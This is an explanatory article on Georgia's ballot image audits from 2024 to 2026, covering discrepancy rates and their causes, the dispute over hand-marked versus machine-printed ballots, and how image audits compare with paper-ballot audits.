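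The 2025 total includes two ballots with text that nobody could read. In other years the company listed such ballots separately, including 102 in May 2026. None of the discrepancies changed a winner.

CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) gives an accuracy of 99.999% for November 2026. But the published totals, 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots, give 99.995% for all ballots together. The reported figure implies about a fifth as many discrepancies or a different denominator. CBS News doesn't explain the calculation, but the figure may refer only to machine-printed ballots, for which the company's report on May also gave 99.999%.

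### What caused the discrepancies

A discrepancy means only that two records of a ballot disagree. Either one may be wrong, and sometimes neither is.

| Cause | November 2024 | November 2025 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different decisions about a mark or write-in | 87 | 11 | 74 | 15 |
| Files exported at different times | 0 | 0 | 69 | 1 |
| Devices using different election files | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
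| Another ballot's record attached | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Possible printing fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Wrong record, cause not given | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unreadable text | Separate | 2 | Separate | 0 |

The 69 export problems in May occurred because five counties had exported their images and vote records at different times, so the software compared one ballot's image with another ballot's record. These were not misreadings, and the vote totals didn't change.

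The first row includes errors by both machines and people. In Muscogee County, officials had assigned votes on 13 ballots to candidates the voters clearly hadn't chosen, and the scanner had missed faint or unusual marks on another 8. The May report doesn't separate the two kinds of error in the other 53. Scanners therefore missed or misjudged marks on between 8 and 61 of the 43,833 hand-marked ballots, or between about 1 in 5,500 and 1 in 700. Even the higher figure may be too low, because both programs used the same black-and-white images and could have missed the same faint marks.

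No confidence threshold could catch the fault that affected three ballots in Fulton County. The text and QR code on each sheet agreed, but the scanner attached the record of a ballot it had scanned earlier. In Candler County, a disqualified candidate was still listed on one touchscreen device but not on the scanner, and the mismatch shifted the votes that followed. On some of the 12 affected ballots, a "yes" on a local sales tax became a "no".

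The discrepancy totals also leave out problems that counties corrected during the audit. In 2024 Barrow County had reported test results instead of real votes for two batches, and Wilkinson County had scanned postal ballots with old election files, which gave wrong results for the contests on the back. The software found both errors by comparing images with vote records. Finding them was probably more useful than finding the 87 discrepancies in the final total, because each error affected whole groups of ballots.

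### The dispute over hand-marked ballots

In July 2026 Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, used the June results to argue against hand-marked ballots, which leading Republicans wanted to replace the touchscreens (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2026) reported that all 23 discrepancies were on hand-marked ballots and none on the 1,079,408 machine-printed ones. It estimated that the same rate would produce some 3,500 discrepancies in a presidential election with 5 million ballots.

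The Georgia political blog Peach Pundit called the claim cherry-picking. *The whole story on the 23 Hand Marked Paper Ballots* noted that seven of the 23 came from what the audit report listed as a printing issue in McDuffie County and one from a data export. It also noted that the announcement left out 16 machine-printed ballots with discrepancies in May. The seven McDuffie voters had marked their choices clearly, but the system recorded no vote in the contest. The auditors suspected the printing but said they couldn't be sure without further investigation.

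The blog is right that the headline was misleading, but it goes too far in blaming all 16 on the touchscreen devices, because a scanner fault caused the three in Fulton. Raffensperger has a point about voters' marks, since people can disagree about a faint tick but not about a printed name. Even the 15 remaining discrepancies in June came from only 32,448 hand-marked ballots.

His office's forecasts are less convincing. A month earlier, Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026) used the May results to predict almost 17,000 discrepancies among 5 million hand-marked ballots, about five times the later estimate. Without export, printing and set-up problems, the two forecasts would fall to about 8,400 and 2,300. Georgia's hand-marked ballots are also mainly postal and provisional, and officials scan these centrally. If people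 marked ballots by hand at polling places, a scanner could return some of the doubtful ones for correction.

The comparison also favours machine-printed ballots because the audit checks whether the QR code matches the text on the same sheet, not whether the text matches what the voter wanted. If a device printed the wrong name and the voter didn't notice, the code and the text could still agree.

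### Checking images and checking paper

The main objection to Georgia's method is that it relies on images, which can differ from the ballots. A scan can lose part of a sheet, as happened in May 2026 when the backs of three ballots came out blank. In June, rescanning one ballot in Murray County overwrote the image of another. Someone could also alter images on purpose, and if they changed the vote records to match, a second program wouldn't detect the change.

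Enhanced Voting accepts much of this. Its reports cite research on altering ballot images automatically, co-written by its director of security, Matt Bernhard. Wilson and colleagues say they have no reason to think anyone tampered with Georgia's files, but they acknowledge that voting systems don't yet attach cryptographic signatures that would help prove nobody did. They call audits of the paper ballots "essential" for software independence, which means an undetected software fault can't cause an undetectable change in who wins.

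*Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2025) describes a ballot in Hall County whose printed text disagreed with its vote record. The county could settle what the ballots contained only by going back to the paper, so it rescanned the batch and certified corrected totals.

Raffensperger replied that the 2024 audit showed the system "works accurately and can be trusted", The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Georgia's hand counts answer the objection better because they don't rely on the images. Wilson and colleagues add that people count too slowly and imprecisely to check everything on paper, and that a hand count might not have been exact enough to resolve a one-vote difference.

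Each method can find errors that the other would almost certainly miss. A random sample of 1,243 ballots from the May election would have had about a 0.2% chance of including any of Fulton's three, while the image audit covered every ballot and all 1,785 contests. But checking images can't reveal a pencil mark that the scanner didn't capture. An office that wants to rely on images can test them by comparing randomly chosen paper ballots with their scans. If all of a sample of 3,000 match, no more than about 1 image in 1,000 is likely to be wrong.
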